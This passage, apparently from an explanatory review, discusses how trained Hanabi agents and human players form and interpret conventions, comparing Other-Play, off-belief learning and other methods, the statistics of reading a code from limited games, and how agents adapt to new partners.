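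Programming choices seem to matter more in Hanabi. In the 2020 experiments, Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly, but agents with more complicated networks developed different strategies and scored lower together. The learning algorithm may matter too. In the *Off-Belief Learning* experiments, which used a form of Q-learning and included the extra prediction task, Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 points in cross-play. When Muglich and colleagues combined Other-Play with IPPO, their agents averaged 8.61 in cross-play. Both groups scored about 24 in self-play. No one paired the two groups with each other, so we don't know how well they would cooperate. But given the gap in their cross-play scores, we can infer little about how compatible agents' codes are from the fact that they were trained with Other-Play.

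### Swapping more than colours

Muglich and colleagues extend the idea of relabelling to codes that are equally good even though their labels aren't interchangeable. In one of their examples, two players choose between two actions. If both choose the first, they earn a point immediately, and if both choose the second, they earn it one turn later. Swapping the actions changes when they earn the point, so it isn't a relabelling in Other-Play's sense. But the total score is the same either way, and two strangers could easily choose different actions.

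An expected return symmetry is a transformation of an agent's moves and observations that turns any optimal self-play policy into another optimal one. Every rearrangement of Hanabi's colours qualifies, but other transformations may too.

The program finds these transformations by trial. For Hanabi, each designer in the experiment first trains six self-play agents. There are 190 ways to exchange two of the game's 20 moves, and the program tries 64 of them. For each one, it trains a small network to alter what the agents observe so that they still score well with the two moves exchanged. It keeps the 11 transformations that work best. The designer then trains new agents with Other-Play, using these transformations instead of colour rearrangements. The transformations are only approximate. In one check, the agents' average score fell from about 24.0 points to about 23.3 after a transformation.

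This raised the average cross-play score from 8.61 to 21.64, compared with 4.02 for ordinary self-play with the same algorithm. The improvement is large within this experiment, but Other-Play had already scored at least as high in 2021 with different training. The method also depends on which self-play agents it starts from, and it considers only transformations that match moves and observations one to one.

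In an appendix on interpretability, Muglich and colleagues give conditional action tables for the agent with the highest cross-play score from each of the two Other-Play groups. Of the two, the agent trained with expected return symmetries more consistently uses rank hints to mean "play slot 5". This consistency makes the convention easier for an analyst to find, and someone could explain it in one sentence. But a pair could use colour hints or another slot instead. The researchers didn't ask people to interpret or follow the convention.

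### What the player knew about the card

The two cross-play tests compare agents with each other. Hu and colleagues also examined individual plays, sorting the cards an agent played by whether it knew their colour, rank, both or neither. This knowledge can come from hints or from counting visible cards. If an agent often plays cards it knows little about and still scores well, it must be getting information from conventions.

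They used this measure to check agents they trained with off-belief learning (OBL). In self-play, an agent learns what its partner's moves imply because it trains with the partner that makes them. OBL removes this source of meaning. At each turn, the agent interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but plans as if both players will follow the new policy π₁ from then on.

At level 1, π₀ picks moves at random. A random player is no more likely to name red when the red card is playable than when it is useless, so Ben takes Ann's hint literally and doesn't play. Ann still has a reason to give hints because she expects Ben to use the facts well later.

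For this, the program needs a second network that learns to predict a player's hand on the assumption that π₀ made the past moves. During training, the program draws a hand from those predictions, plays out the next moves from there and uses the result to evaluate the agent's choice. Hu and colleagues point out that giving an ordinary agent the literal probabilities as an extra input wouldn't be enough, because it could still develop conventions.

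A game about a light bulb illustrates the method. Ann sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Ben has to guess which it is. Ann can turn on the light or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Ben can see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Ben earns 10 points for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gets half a point if he declines to guess.

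Self-play agents learn to signal with the light, but "on" means dog in some runs and cat in others. Partners with the same code earn 10 points, and partners with opposite codes lose 10. If the two codes are equally common, agents from different runs average zero when paired at random.

A level 1 OBL agent in Ben's place would learn nothing from the light, because a random player would turn it on for either pet. Guessing would earn ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0 points on average, so he would take the half point. Ann can therefore expect 0.5 from the light, 1 from ending the game, and −5 + 10 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it, and the pair earns 5 points whichever training run each agent comes from.

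OBL treats only the past as random. If Ann also expected Ben to respond at random, removing the barrier would be worth −5 + (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3, or about −4.8, and she would take the 1 point instead. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained on that assumption took the 1 point.

Level 2 repeats the training with the level 1 policy as π₀, and each later level likewise uses the policy from the level before. Ben now assumes that Ann tends to share useful facts, so when she hints at a card, he considers it more likely to be worth playing. If she avoids a move that looks good to him, he can also infer that she has probably seen a reason against it.

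Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Separate runs should therefore reach the same policy, and none of its conventions should depend on chance. In practice, the higher levels diverged between runs even in the light bulb game, because some situations occur rarely in training and small errors grow from one level to the next.

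In Hanabi, the level 1 agents knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, but Hu and colleagues found that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. These agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play, even though they used almost no conventions. Agents at higher levels played fewer fully identified cards and relied more on what their partners' moves implied.

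Knowledge at the moment of play is a good measure of how literally an agent plays, but it can't distinguish a sensible inference from an arbitrary signal. When Ben plays the red 2 after Ann's hint, he knows only its colour, and he would know just as little if a label code had told him to play a red card. The four categories are also coarse, since at the start of the game a player who knows only that a card is a 1 can play it without risk. The literal failure probability avoids this problem by measuring the risk itself. Neither measure covers conventions about which cards to keep or discard.

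### Playing with a model of people

Researchers can test how well an agent's code fits human play by pairing the agent with a human proxy. Hu and colleagues trained one such proxy, Clone Bot, to imitate recorded games from Board Game Arena. They also paired agents with Rank Bot, one of their Other-Play agents, and with Color Bot, the agent that had received extra rewards for colour hints. The table gives average scores for two-player games under strict scoring.

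| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
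| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents came from the 2020 experiments and had varied network designs, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the other agents. Each K-level agent learns to play well with a partner one level below it, and the lowest level plays randomly.

Self-play scores barely predict the scores in the other columns. SAD, Other-Play and OBL level 4 all average about 24 with copies of themselves, but 0.83, 8.55 and 16.76 respectively with Clone Bot.

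Other-Play's training removes colour labels, and its agents cooperate well with each other. As expected, they also do well with Rank Bot, which is itself an Other-Play agent. They score only 4.05 with Color Bot, which shows how much they depend on using ranks rather than colours to signal "play". K-level agents have no gap between self-play and cross-play. They are weaker players, but they do better than Other-Play agents with Clone Bot.

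OBL level 1 does well in cross-play and relies mainly on the literal content of hints, but it averages only 13.56 with Clone Bot. One likely reason is that people expect their partners to read more into a hint than it literally states. Level 4 agents know less about the cards they play than level 1 agents do, yet they score about 3 points more with Clone Bot, though most of that gain comes at level 2. So playing more literally doesn't necessarily make an agent play more like a person. In three-player games, level 2 was the best OBL level with Clone Bot, averaging 14.09, compared with 12.18 for Other-Play and 17.46 for Clone Bot with copies of itself.

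Agents at the later levels also seem to increasingly use colour hints to mean "play". Between levels 2 and 4, their score with Color Bot rises from 18.74 to 21.78 and their score with Rank Bot falls from 15.99 to 14.46. OBL reaches this convention by a reproducible route, and Hu and colleagues argue, but didn't test, that people can understand it by reasoning through the lower levels.

An agent's score with a proxy trained on human games depends on how familiar its conventions are, as well as how understandable they are. Some of the 2020 Other-Play agents used a colour hint to ask their partner to save a card, or to prepare for a rank hint that would complete its identification. Hu and colleagues played with one of these agents and found the strategy easy to understand, although experienced people don't usually play that way. A proxy might respond badly to it for that reason. An arbitrary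 convention would help an agent's score if the people in the recorded games already knew it. The proxy also only imitates people, and it can't show how quickly a person would come to understand a convention.

### Codes that someone has to explain

The hat codes show that a code can be much easier to describe than to guess. Cox and colleagues published HatBot's code in *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (2015). It is for five players with four cards each. Each possible recommendation has a number, from 0 to 3 for playing slots 1 to 4 and from 4 to 7 for discarding slots 1 to 4. A rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth player clockwise from the hinter stands for 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a colour hint to the same players stands for 4, 5, 6 or 7.

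Suppose Ann wants to recommend that Ben play slot 4, Cara discard slot 3, Dan play slot 2 and Eve discard slot 4. Those recommendations are numbered 3, 6, 1 and 7. The numbers sum to 17, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, so Ann gives a rank hint to Cara, the second player.

Everyone now knows that the remainder is 1. Each receiver subtracts the other three receivers' recommendations, adding 8 as often as necessary to reach a number from 0 to 7:

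- Ben sees 6, 1 and 7, and 1 − 14 = −13, which becomes 3.
- Cara sees 3, 1 and 7, and 1 − 11 = −10, which becomes 6.
- Dan sees 3, 6 and 7, and 1 − 16 = −15, which becomes 1.
- Eve sees 3, 6 and 1, and 1 − 10 = −9, which becomes 7.

One hint has given each of four players a recommendation. It makes no difference which rank Ann named or which of Cara's cards have it. The players also need a fixed list of priorities so that they all assign the same recommendation to a given hand. The list puts playable 5s first, then the playable card of lowest rank, then cards that are no longer useful.

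This code would pass the relabelling test, because it never depends on which colour a player names. But the eight hints could be numbered in any of 8! = 40,320 ways, and all would work equally well. A newcomer who saw Ann point out Cara's 3s would have no reason to think of sums and remainders.

Cox and colleagues believe that people who knew such a code could use it with a little practice. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi*, however, describes even a simpler version as impractical for people. In that version, the choice between a colour and a rank hint shows whether the number of playable leftmost cards is even or odd. Some players have nevertheless designed hat systems for their own use. *Hat with finesses (for 4p+)* builds on one called Reactor, in which some colour hints in a three-player game call for one play and one discard, and the equivalent rank hints call for two plays.

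Human conventions like these raise an objection to the whole distinction, because it seems unfair to criticise trained agents for having arbitrary rules if people teach each other such rules too. The H-Group's choice of the oldest untouched card as the chop is arbitrary in much the same way, and on Lewis's definition every convention could have been different.

An arbitrary convention can still be easy to understand. For example, people can see why players agree on a chop (the card to discard next), so a newcomer has to learn only which card it is. Bard and colleagues note that written guides to advanced conventions often explain the reasoning behind each one. They also consider it impractical for people to memorise a detailed policy or to expect others to do so. A few rules with reasons behind them are therefore much easier to learn than a long list of special cases.

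By that standard, some of what agents learn would be easy to teach. A person could memorise agent B's five colour hints in a minute. Its hint of "2" is harder to teach because someone must first work out when it means slot 1 and when it means slot 5.

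## Why do few observed games leave a code's meaning uncertain?

An analyst could sort agent B's hints of "2" by circumstance, such as which cards they touched and how far the game had progressed, to separate the hint's two meanings. But each division leaves fewer cases in each group, so even a large set of games can quickly become too small if a rule depends on two or three circumstances.

### How quickly the cases run out

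Suppose we observe 100 games of 60 moves each, which is about the usual length when two people play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) published 1,858 such two-player games, with an average of 65 moves. A hint that makes up 3% of our 6,000 moves occurs 180 times. Its meaning might depend on which of the five slots it touches and on whether the game is in its early, middle or late stage. That makes 15 contexts, with an average of 12 cases in each.

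In practice, some contexts occur much more often than others. Fukushima and Puphal described every card that OBL agents played by six features, including the partner's last move, the hints the card had received, its position and the number of hint tokens left. At each training level, they found between 303 and 374 combinations of these features. The 70 to 90 most common combinations covered 90% of the plays, so more than 200 others made up the remaining 10%.

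Now suppose that in one context the partner plays its newest card in eight cases out of ten. The observed rate is 80%, but the underlying rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Eight out of ten gives a range of 49% to 94%. At the low end the partner plays its newest card only about half the time, and at the high end it almost always does. With 80 cases out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

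A partner may sometimes break a rule even if it held in every observed case. If the partner breaks it at rate r, the chance of seeing no exception in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. Twelve cases without an exception are therefore compatible with an exception rate of up to about 25% (22% by the exact formula). An analyst would need about 300 such cases to lower that limit to 1%.

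These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but moves in Hanabi aren't. Moves in the same game share a deck and a history, and the same two people bring their habits to every game. Fukushima and Puphal had 425 human games by 95 pairs, and estimated the uncertainty in the average convention gap by repeatedly drawing random samples from them. The 95% interval was 1.7 percentage points wide when they drew whole games, and 4.2 points wide when they drew whole pairs with all the games each pair had played.

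### Readings that agree most of the time

More cases help only if the possible readings predict different things. Suppose "red" could mean either "your newest card is playable" or "the card I touched is playable". When the hint touches only the newest card, both readings predict that the partner will play it, so no number of such cases can distinguish them. Only hints that touch some other card can, and an agent may rarely give those. BAD, for example, often points out a playable newest card by naming that card's colour or rank. If nine of the 12 hints in a context touch only the newest card, the analyst has three useful cases left.

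A likelihood ratio measures how strongly those cases favour one reading over the other. Suppose that when the readings disagree, the partner plays its newest card with probability 0.8 if the "newest" reading is right and 0.2 if the other is. Each play of the newest card then multiplies the odds in favour of "newest" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and any other action divides them by 4. Five plays of the newest card in a row favour "newest" by 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. Three plays and two exceptions favour it by only 4³ ÷ 4², or 4 to 1.

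Luck has a large effect with so few cases. If "newest" is the right reading, five cases will all support it 33% of the time, split four to one in its favour 41% of the time, and split three to two in its favour 20% of the time. In the remaining 6%, most of the cases will support the wrong reading.

An analyst also has to combine the ratio with how plausible each reading was beforehand. Someone who initially thought "newest" 100 times less likely than "touched" should favour it by only about 10 to 1 after five successes. The ratio compares only two readings, and a third, "play the newest card unless you already know that another card is playable", might predict the same five plays equally well.

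Even a very large sample can leave more than one plausible reading of a code. Fukushima and Puphal found that level 5 OBL agents sometimes do something else after a colour hint and play the hinted card much later. These delayed plays have a convention gap of about 62 percentage points, the largest of any category in a sample of about 62,000 plays. The original hint may have marked the card as playable, or the partner may have conveyed this later by not giving a warning. The size of the gap can't distinguish these explanations, because the play would be expected to succeed under either one.

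### Patterns that arise by chance

Searching a large table for signals produces false alarms. Suppose an analyst compares each of the 400 entries in a conditional action table with the base rate, and flags any difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if the players ignored each other's moves, the test would flag about 400 × 0.05 = 20 entries.

The analyst could demand much stronger evidence, such as a probability below 0.05/400, but would then miss many real signals that occur rarely. Fukushima and Puphal use a less strict procedure, published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995. It ranks the results by their probability of arising by chance, lowest first, and finds the last result k whose probability is no more than 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The analyst accepts that result and all those ranked above it. With 400 entries, the limit for the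 tenth result is 0.125%. The procedure aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the accepted results on average.

Single-number summaries of a table have a similar problem. Mutual information measures how much one move reveals about the next:

I = Σ P(a, b) ln [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))]

where the sum covers every pair of moves a and b. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the moves are unrelated, but an estimate from a limited number of games will almost always be higher, because random unevenness in the counts looks like a connection. The average excess is roughly

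(rows − 1)(columns − 1) ÷ 2N

where N is the number of pairs of consecutive moves. For a 20 by 20 table and N = 200, or a little over three games, this is 19 × 19 ÷ 400, or about 0.9 nats. The maximum possible value is ln 20, or about 3 nats. So two players who paid no attention to each other could appear to have a substantial code. With 6,000 pairs the excess falls to about 0.03 nats. The formula is only approximate for such sparse tables, but an analyst can check it by shuffling the replies at random and calculating the mutual information again.

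A pattern also looks stronger in the games that suggested it than in new ones. Suppose a partner makes 12 replies in one context, each chosen at random from 20 equally likely moves. In 36% of such contexts, at least one move will appear three or more times, which is at least five times its true rate. An analyst who looked for the most common reply in each of 15 such contexts would find about five of these false signals. Most would disappear in new games.

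Fukushima and Puphal had a milder form of this problem. They tested eight of a level 5 agent's conventions by blocking the plays that relied on them. For one convention, this gave a score 0.25 points higher than blocking other plays at random. Because this result differed from the other seven, they repeated the test with a preregistered plan, and the difference shrank to 0.12 points. They concluded that picking one result out of eight had exaggerated the first estimate.

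### Why more self-play doesn't settle everything

An analyst who has the trained agent can generate thousands of games, which provide plenty of examples of common signals. But self-play games contain only the situations that the agent's code leads to. If an agent hints red only when the newest card is red, its self-play games will never show how its partner would respond to a red hint that doesn't include the newest card.

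Some situations may be very rare. One example is indirect reference, in which a hint touches one card but leads the partner to play another. Among level 5 OBL agents, 0.28% of plays come straight after a colour hint that touched a different card. These agents play about 25 cards per game, so this happens about once in 14 games. An analyst would need about 2,600 games to get 12 cases in each of 15 contexts, even if every context came up equally often.

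Good partners also have a reason to avoid ambiguous signals, but those signals are often the ones that would help an observer decide between two readings of the code. The better the agents are at avoiding them, the less an observer can learn from their games about what an unusual hint would mean.

Training has little influence on what agents do in situations that hardly ever arise, so their behaviour there may be accidental. Fukushima and Puphal compared five OBL training runs at each level and found that the runs differed only slightly in the categories that covered the most plays, but much more in rare categories. At level 4, for example, the convention gap for one group of plays on cards that had received no hint ranged from about 18 to 48 percentage points. An analyst could measure one agent's gap precisely by running enough games, but the result might apply only to that training run.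 If the partner's response never mattered enough for training to shape it, there may be no convention to discover.

### Ways to get better evidence

An analyst with access to the agent can create the situations that self-play lacks. To tell the two readings of "red" apart, the analyst could set up positions where the hint touches only slot 2 and see whether the partner plays slot 2 or its newest card. Repeating this with different decks would show how consistent the response is. An agent with a memory also needs a complete history of moves leading to each position, and that history should be plausible in a real game. Otherwise, its response may be as accidental as its behaviour in rare situations.

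A different partner can have the same effect. In self-play, level 5 OBL agents fail only 0.8% of the time when they play a card straight after a colour hint touches it. Fukushima and Puphal paired one with a level 1 agent, which gives hints for their literal content. The level 5 agent still made these plays, and 13.3% of them failed. This suggests that it treats the hint itself as a signal to play, without waiting for other information that would make the play safe. Self-play couldn't show this, because the partner gives the hint only when the play is likely to work.

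Analysts can also force an agent to act differently. In Fukushima and Puphal's experiments, whenever a level 5 agent was about to make a certain kind of play, the program removed that option and the agent took its next choice. Any such interference disrupts the game, so they also blocked plays at random, at the same rate and with the same 1,000 decks. Blocking the category of play that contributed most to the convention gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Only the difference of 0.12 points could be due to the convention itself, and its 95% interval included zero.

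However, a small loss from blocking one convention doesn't prove that the convention is unimportant. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked the top eight categories together, the agents lost 1.84 points, but the losses from blocking each category separately added up to 0.77. The agents seem to have other ways to get the same cards played, so blocking one signal mostly moves those plays to other situations.

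Someone who has only fixed records can't run these experiments, but can look for patterns in some of the games and measure them in the rest. Fukushima and Puphal split their games in half to do this, and merged categories that had too few plays. A stricter test is to write down an interpretation of the code and use it to predict moves in new games. This also reveals gaps in the interpretation, because a vague one can't be used to predict moves.

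If a code treats all five colours alike, an analyst can get more cases by combining the hints for all of them. Eight successes out of ten might then become 40 out of 50, which narrows the 95% interval from 49%–94% to 67%–89%. This makes sense for agents trained with Other-Play, which can't rely on colour names. The analyst should compare the colours first, though, because agent B's red and yellow hints call for different plays, and combining them would make two clear rules look like one unreliable rule.

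Some uncertainty will usually remain, and the analyst should state it. "Red means play your newest card" is less useful than "the partner played its newest card after eight of ten red hints, but seven of those hints touched that card". The longer version shows that more red hints that don't touch the newest card would settle the matter.

### What a new partner can learn from a few games

A person playing with an agent has far less evidence than an analyst. Over three games of 60 moves each, a hint that makes up 3% of moves occurs about five times. The person can try different hints, but can't replay a position or run a thousand games with the same decks. But people already have expectations about sensible play, which rule out most possible codes, and they don't need to understand the whole code to cooperate.

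People can settle on simple conventions quickly. In a study in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), pairs of people repeated a small coordination task. In one version, the partners in three pairs chose different actions on their first try, and all three pairs had matched by their fifth. But each player had only a few actions to choose from, whereas a Hanabi code covers many signals, each of which may depend on the position.

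Bard and colleagues proposed a test of this ability for computer agents. An agent would receive records of ten games that a new team had played on its own, then play a single game with that team. At 60 moves per game, the records would contain about 18 examples of a hint that makes up 3% of moves, an average of just over one for each of 15 contexts. A year later, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* that they knew of no published agent that used such records.

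Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how long trained agents take to adapt if they simply continue training with a new partner. They took five learners, including ordinary self-play agents, Other-Play agents and an OBL agent, and trained each with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. Their measure, adaptation regret, is the number of points lost along the way:

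regret after T games = 25 × T − total points scored

An agent that averaged 15 points over 100 games would have a regret of 2,500 − 1,500 = 1,000.

Nekoei and colleagues report that adapting to a partner from a different method or network design took millions of games. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that no method adapted well in fewer than thousands of games, even with careful tuning. A person playing ten games a day would need more than three months to play 1,000.

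Agents that cooperated well with strangers from the start didn't necessarily learn faster. With the most varied set of partners, a plain self-play agent and the OBL agent began with similar scores. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the OBL agent overtook it only after 200,000.

These numbers reflect a slow way of learning, in which each batch of games changes the network only slightly. They don't show how much a single game reveals. An agent that starts with a list of possible codes can learn much faster, because it only has to work out which one fits. Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, gave their agent seven candidate policies, three from trained agents and four from hand-written programs. It updates its belief about the partner with Bayes' rule:

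P(policy | moves) ∝ P(moves | policy) × P(policy)

The partner's moves are hard to interpret because they also depend on the agent's own hand, which the agent can't see. At each turn the program therefore draws a possible hand that fits its current guess about the partner's policy, then a policy that fits that hand. It drops any policy that would almost never have made the observed move. The agent then plays as if it were a copy of the policy it has drawn most often so far.

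When the partner's policy was on the list, this was usually enough to identify it within one game. Average scores with the seven partners ranged from 13.8 to 23.0, compared with 5.1 to 10.2 without adaptation. The agent sometimes confused two of the hand-written programs, Holmesbot and Valuebot, but this did little harm because those two cooperate well with each other.

When Zand and colleagues removed the partner's policy from the list, average scores in a single game fell to between 9.9 and 14.3. They rose to between 11.1 and 17.3 when the agent could carry its choice across four games with the same partner. The best remaining candidates would have scored 12.8 to 17.5, so more games with that partner could add little, because the agent could only choose among codes it already had.

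Canaan and colleagues tried to identify a partner's general style instead of its exact policy. Their agent estimated how often the partner gives hints and how much it knows about the cards it plays, then chose a response to suit that style. In one comparison, an agent given the correct style averaged 12.99 points, one that always used the same general strategy averaged 12.25, and one that had to estimate the style during play averaged only 10.37. Canaan and colleagues think the agent's own behaviour interfered with its estimate. For example, if the agent gives few hints, its partner will know less about the cards it plays and may seem more reckless than it is.

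Newer methods for cooperative tasks try to adapt to new partners without a fixed list or further training. For example, the network in *CooT* (2025) uses the full record of play with a new partner to choose actions that suit that partner.

Another option is to imitate recorded games. *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) tested this in four-player Hanabi, and its preferred method adapted best after 1,000 recorded moves, or about 17 games of 60 moves. But the study measured how well the agent predicted a team's moves, not how well it played with that team.

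Dizdarević and colleagues deliberately released a small set of human games and tested agents over 1,000 games with human proxies trained on more than 100,000 two-player games. An agent that only imitated the small set predicted people's moves better than an OBL level 4 agent, but it averaged just 2.12 points with the proxies, with a median of zero. Imitators often fail in situations that their recorded games don't cover, which especially hurts their scores under strict scoring.

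Training a second agent to cooperate with the imitator raised the average much higher, to 19.41. The average was 22.59 when the imitator had learned from the full set of games, although the proxies had learned from those games too. The OBL agent, which had never seen a human game, averaged 21.04.

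## Which conventions do people and trained agents share?

Experienced human players and OBL agents share at least one important convention, in which a colour hint tells the partner to play the card it touches. People also use hints to get an untouched card played, which OBL agents hardly ever do. Fukushima and Puphal found both patterns by comparing the convention gap (the mean literal failure probability of the cards played minus the share that failed) across situations.

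Across all plays, Fukushima and colleagues found a gap of 26.2 percentage points in games between people. For OBL agents, the gap rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. But two groups could have the same overall gap and use quite different conventions. The gap doesn't measure skill either, since the level 5 agents had a smaller gap than the people but averaged 24.16 points per game to the people's 18.52.

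### Sorting plays by situation

The human games came from hanab.live, the website where the H-Group plays. After removing unfinished games and suspected bots, Fukushima and Puphal had 9,017 plays by 155 people. They compared these with plays from 1,000 games at OBL level 1 and 5,000 games at each higher level.

They first sorted the plays into five situations chosen in advance. In the first two, the partner has just touched the played card with a colour hint or a rank hint. In the third, an earlier hint touched it. In the last two, no hint has touched it, and it is either the newest card or an older one.

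They also let the data suggest finer categories. A combination of features, such as the partner's last move and the card's position, became a category if it occurred often enough in one half of the games. They then measured its gap in the other half. To estimate a gap to within 5 points, a category needs about

n = (1.96 × s ÷ 0.05)²

plays, where s is the standard deviation of the difference between a play's literal failure probability and its result (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). This gave minimum sizes from 52 plays at level 1 to 139 at level 5.

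At level 5, the 105 finer categories accounted for 57% of the variation in that difference from play to play, compared with 21.5% for the five situations.

The table below gives each situation's share of all plays, followed by its convention gap in percentage points. The last two rows cover plays made straight after a hint that touched a different card, so they overlap with the rows above. Fukushima and Puphal give only the shares for these two rows at level 1.

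| Situation | People, first set | People, second set | OBL level 1 | OBL level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour hint has just touched the card | 29.0% (+40.9) | 31.5% (+42.7) | 18.1% (+1.0) | 40.4% (+40.3) |
| Rank hint has just touched the card | 24.5% (+20.1) | 21.6% (+22.1) | 36.9% (+3.7) | 24.3% (+11.9) |
| An earlier hint touched the card | 41.1% (+16.8) | 45.2% (+19.4) | 40.6% (+1.3) | 33.7% (+6.4) |
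| Untouched, newest card | 2.9% (+48.8) | 1.1% (+37.2) | 2.0% (−13.9) | 0.8% (+23.5) |
| Untouched, older card | 2.5% (+43.2) | 0.7% (+35.3) | 2.3% (−9.8) | 0.7% (+18.3) |
| Colour hint has just touched a different card | 2.64% (+61.3) | 1.08% (+48.9) | 0.40% | 0.28% (+13.7) |
| Rank hint has just touched a different card | 1.33% (+41.1) | 0.81% (+39.9) | 0.92% | 0.19% (+10.3) |

The second set is the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. None of them are in the first set, but they come from the same website and community, and they include only games in which the players scored at least 13 points and did not lose their third life. The gaps in the two sets correlate at 0.97 across the finer categories, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. So the pattern probably isn't due to which games the researchers happened to collect, but it may be specific to this community.

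### A colour hint means "play this card"

The most common play at level 5 is a card that the partner has just touched with a colour hint. The player often knows the card's colour but not its rank, so the play looks reckless if the hint is taken literally. These plays have a mean literal failure probability of 41.1%, but only 0.8% of them fail. They account for about three-quarters of level 5's overall gap between literal failure probability and actual failure rate.

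Ben makes the same kind of play when he plays his red 2 after Ann names red. People do this less often than level 5 agents, but with almost the same gap. The convention treats all five colours alike, and a newcomer could work it out from the players' shared aims. There are alternatives, though. Hu and colleagues' Other-Play agents use rank hints to mean "play" instead.

People seem to need fewer than five levels of OBL reasoning to reach this point. In the categories where a colour hint has just touched the newest card, the OBL gap is already 47 to 55 points at level 2, and higher levels add little. The human gap is 51 to 52 points.

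Fukushima and Puphal compared people and agents more broadly, across 21 categories that people and every OBL level enter often enough to measure. They set aside 11 in which the human gap was larger than the gap at any OBL level. In the other 10, the average difference between people and agents fell from 15.9 points at level 1 to 4.1 at level 2. It was another 2.4 points smaller at level 5, but that further reduction was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.6 to 3.5).

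Some of this agreement comes from excluding the categories where people exceed every level, which is bound to raise the measured agreement. With all 21 categories included, the average difference is 10.2 points at level 2 and falls slightly at higher levels.

People also seem to read more into ordinary rank hints and older hints than level 5 agents do. Multiplying shares by gaps shows that cards touched by an earlier hint contribute about 6.9 points to the overall human gap and 2.2 to level 5's. Plays after a hint to a different card contribute about 2.2 points for people and less than 0.1 for level 5. These plays show some of the largest differences but are too rare to explain most of the human gap, although Fukushima and Puphal say that the human advantage is concentrated in them.

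The human and level 5 gaps also differ in timing. In the first five turns, the human gap is 18.3 points and level 5's is 6.8. Both peak in the middle of the game, at 39.2 and 36.7 points. From turn 40 onwards, the human gap is again larger than level 5's in every five-turn period. Level 5's failure rate hardly changes during the game, and its gap rises and falls because the agents make the plays that are riskiest if hints are taken literally in the middle of the game.

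### A finesse between two players

The best-known human example of indirect reference is the finesse. In the three-player finesse described earlier, Ann's hint at Cara's 2 led Ben to play the 1 that had to come first. Under the rule in H-Group's *The Finesse*, the missing card is Ben's newest untouched card, unless it could be a card that hints have already touched.

In a two-player game, the touched card and the card that must be played before it have to be in the same hand. H-Group's *Level 2 Challenge Questions* calls this a self-finesse. Suppose all five stacks are at 1, the discard pile is empty, and neither player has any touched cards. Ben's hand, from oldest to newest, is a green 4, a white 4, a red 3, a blue 4 and a red 2. Ann names "3", which touches only the red 3 in slot 3.

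Ben reasons as follows:

- Slot 3 isn't his chop (the next card he would discard), so Ann isn't asking him to save it. She must want him to play it.
- No stack has reached 2, so no 3 can go down until someone plays a 2.
- Ann can't see her own cards, so she must be counting on a 2 in Ben's hand.
- By agreement, the missing card is his newest untouched card, so he plays slot 5.

The card is the red 2. Ben now knows that the 3 is red too, and can play it on his next turn. One hint gets both cards played, even though it didn't touch the 2.

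If Ann's hand contains no 2s or 3s, Ben's slot 5 could be any of 30 cards, and only the ten 2s are playable. The literal failure probability is 20/30, or about 67%. If one of the stacks had already reached 2, the H-Group's rules wouldn't allow a self-finesse, because the 3 itself might be playable. This restriction leaves Ben fewer possible meanings to consider.

### What people do after a hint to another card

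In the first set of human games, people played an untouched card straight after a colour hint to another card 193 times. These plays had a mean literal failure probability of 69.6%, so about 134 would be expected to fail, but only 11 (5.7%) did. The level 5 agents made this kind of play, after either a colour or a rank hint, only 55 times in 1,000 games. The gap between their mean literal failure probability and their actual failure rate was 2.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

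Fukushima and Puphal match the human plays to the finesse. That works for rank hints, which account for another 93 plays of untouched cards, but it's harder to accept for the 193 plays after colour hints. All the games had two players, and a colour hint touches every card of that colour in the other player's hand. If Ann had named red in the example, she would have touched both the red 2 and the red 3. An untouched card played after "red" can't be red, so it can't be the missing card below a red one.

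*Intro to Referential Sieve* teaches another system, which offers a simpler explanation. In this system, a colour hint means that the partner should play the card next to the touched one, on its newer side. In the guide's example, it is the first turn of a two-player game, and the partner's two newest cards are a red 3 in slot 4 and a blue 1 in slot 5. A hint of "red" touches only slot 4 and means "play slot 5". Given the cards in view, that play has a literal failure probability of two-thirds, close to the average for the 193 plays.

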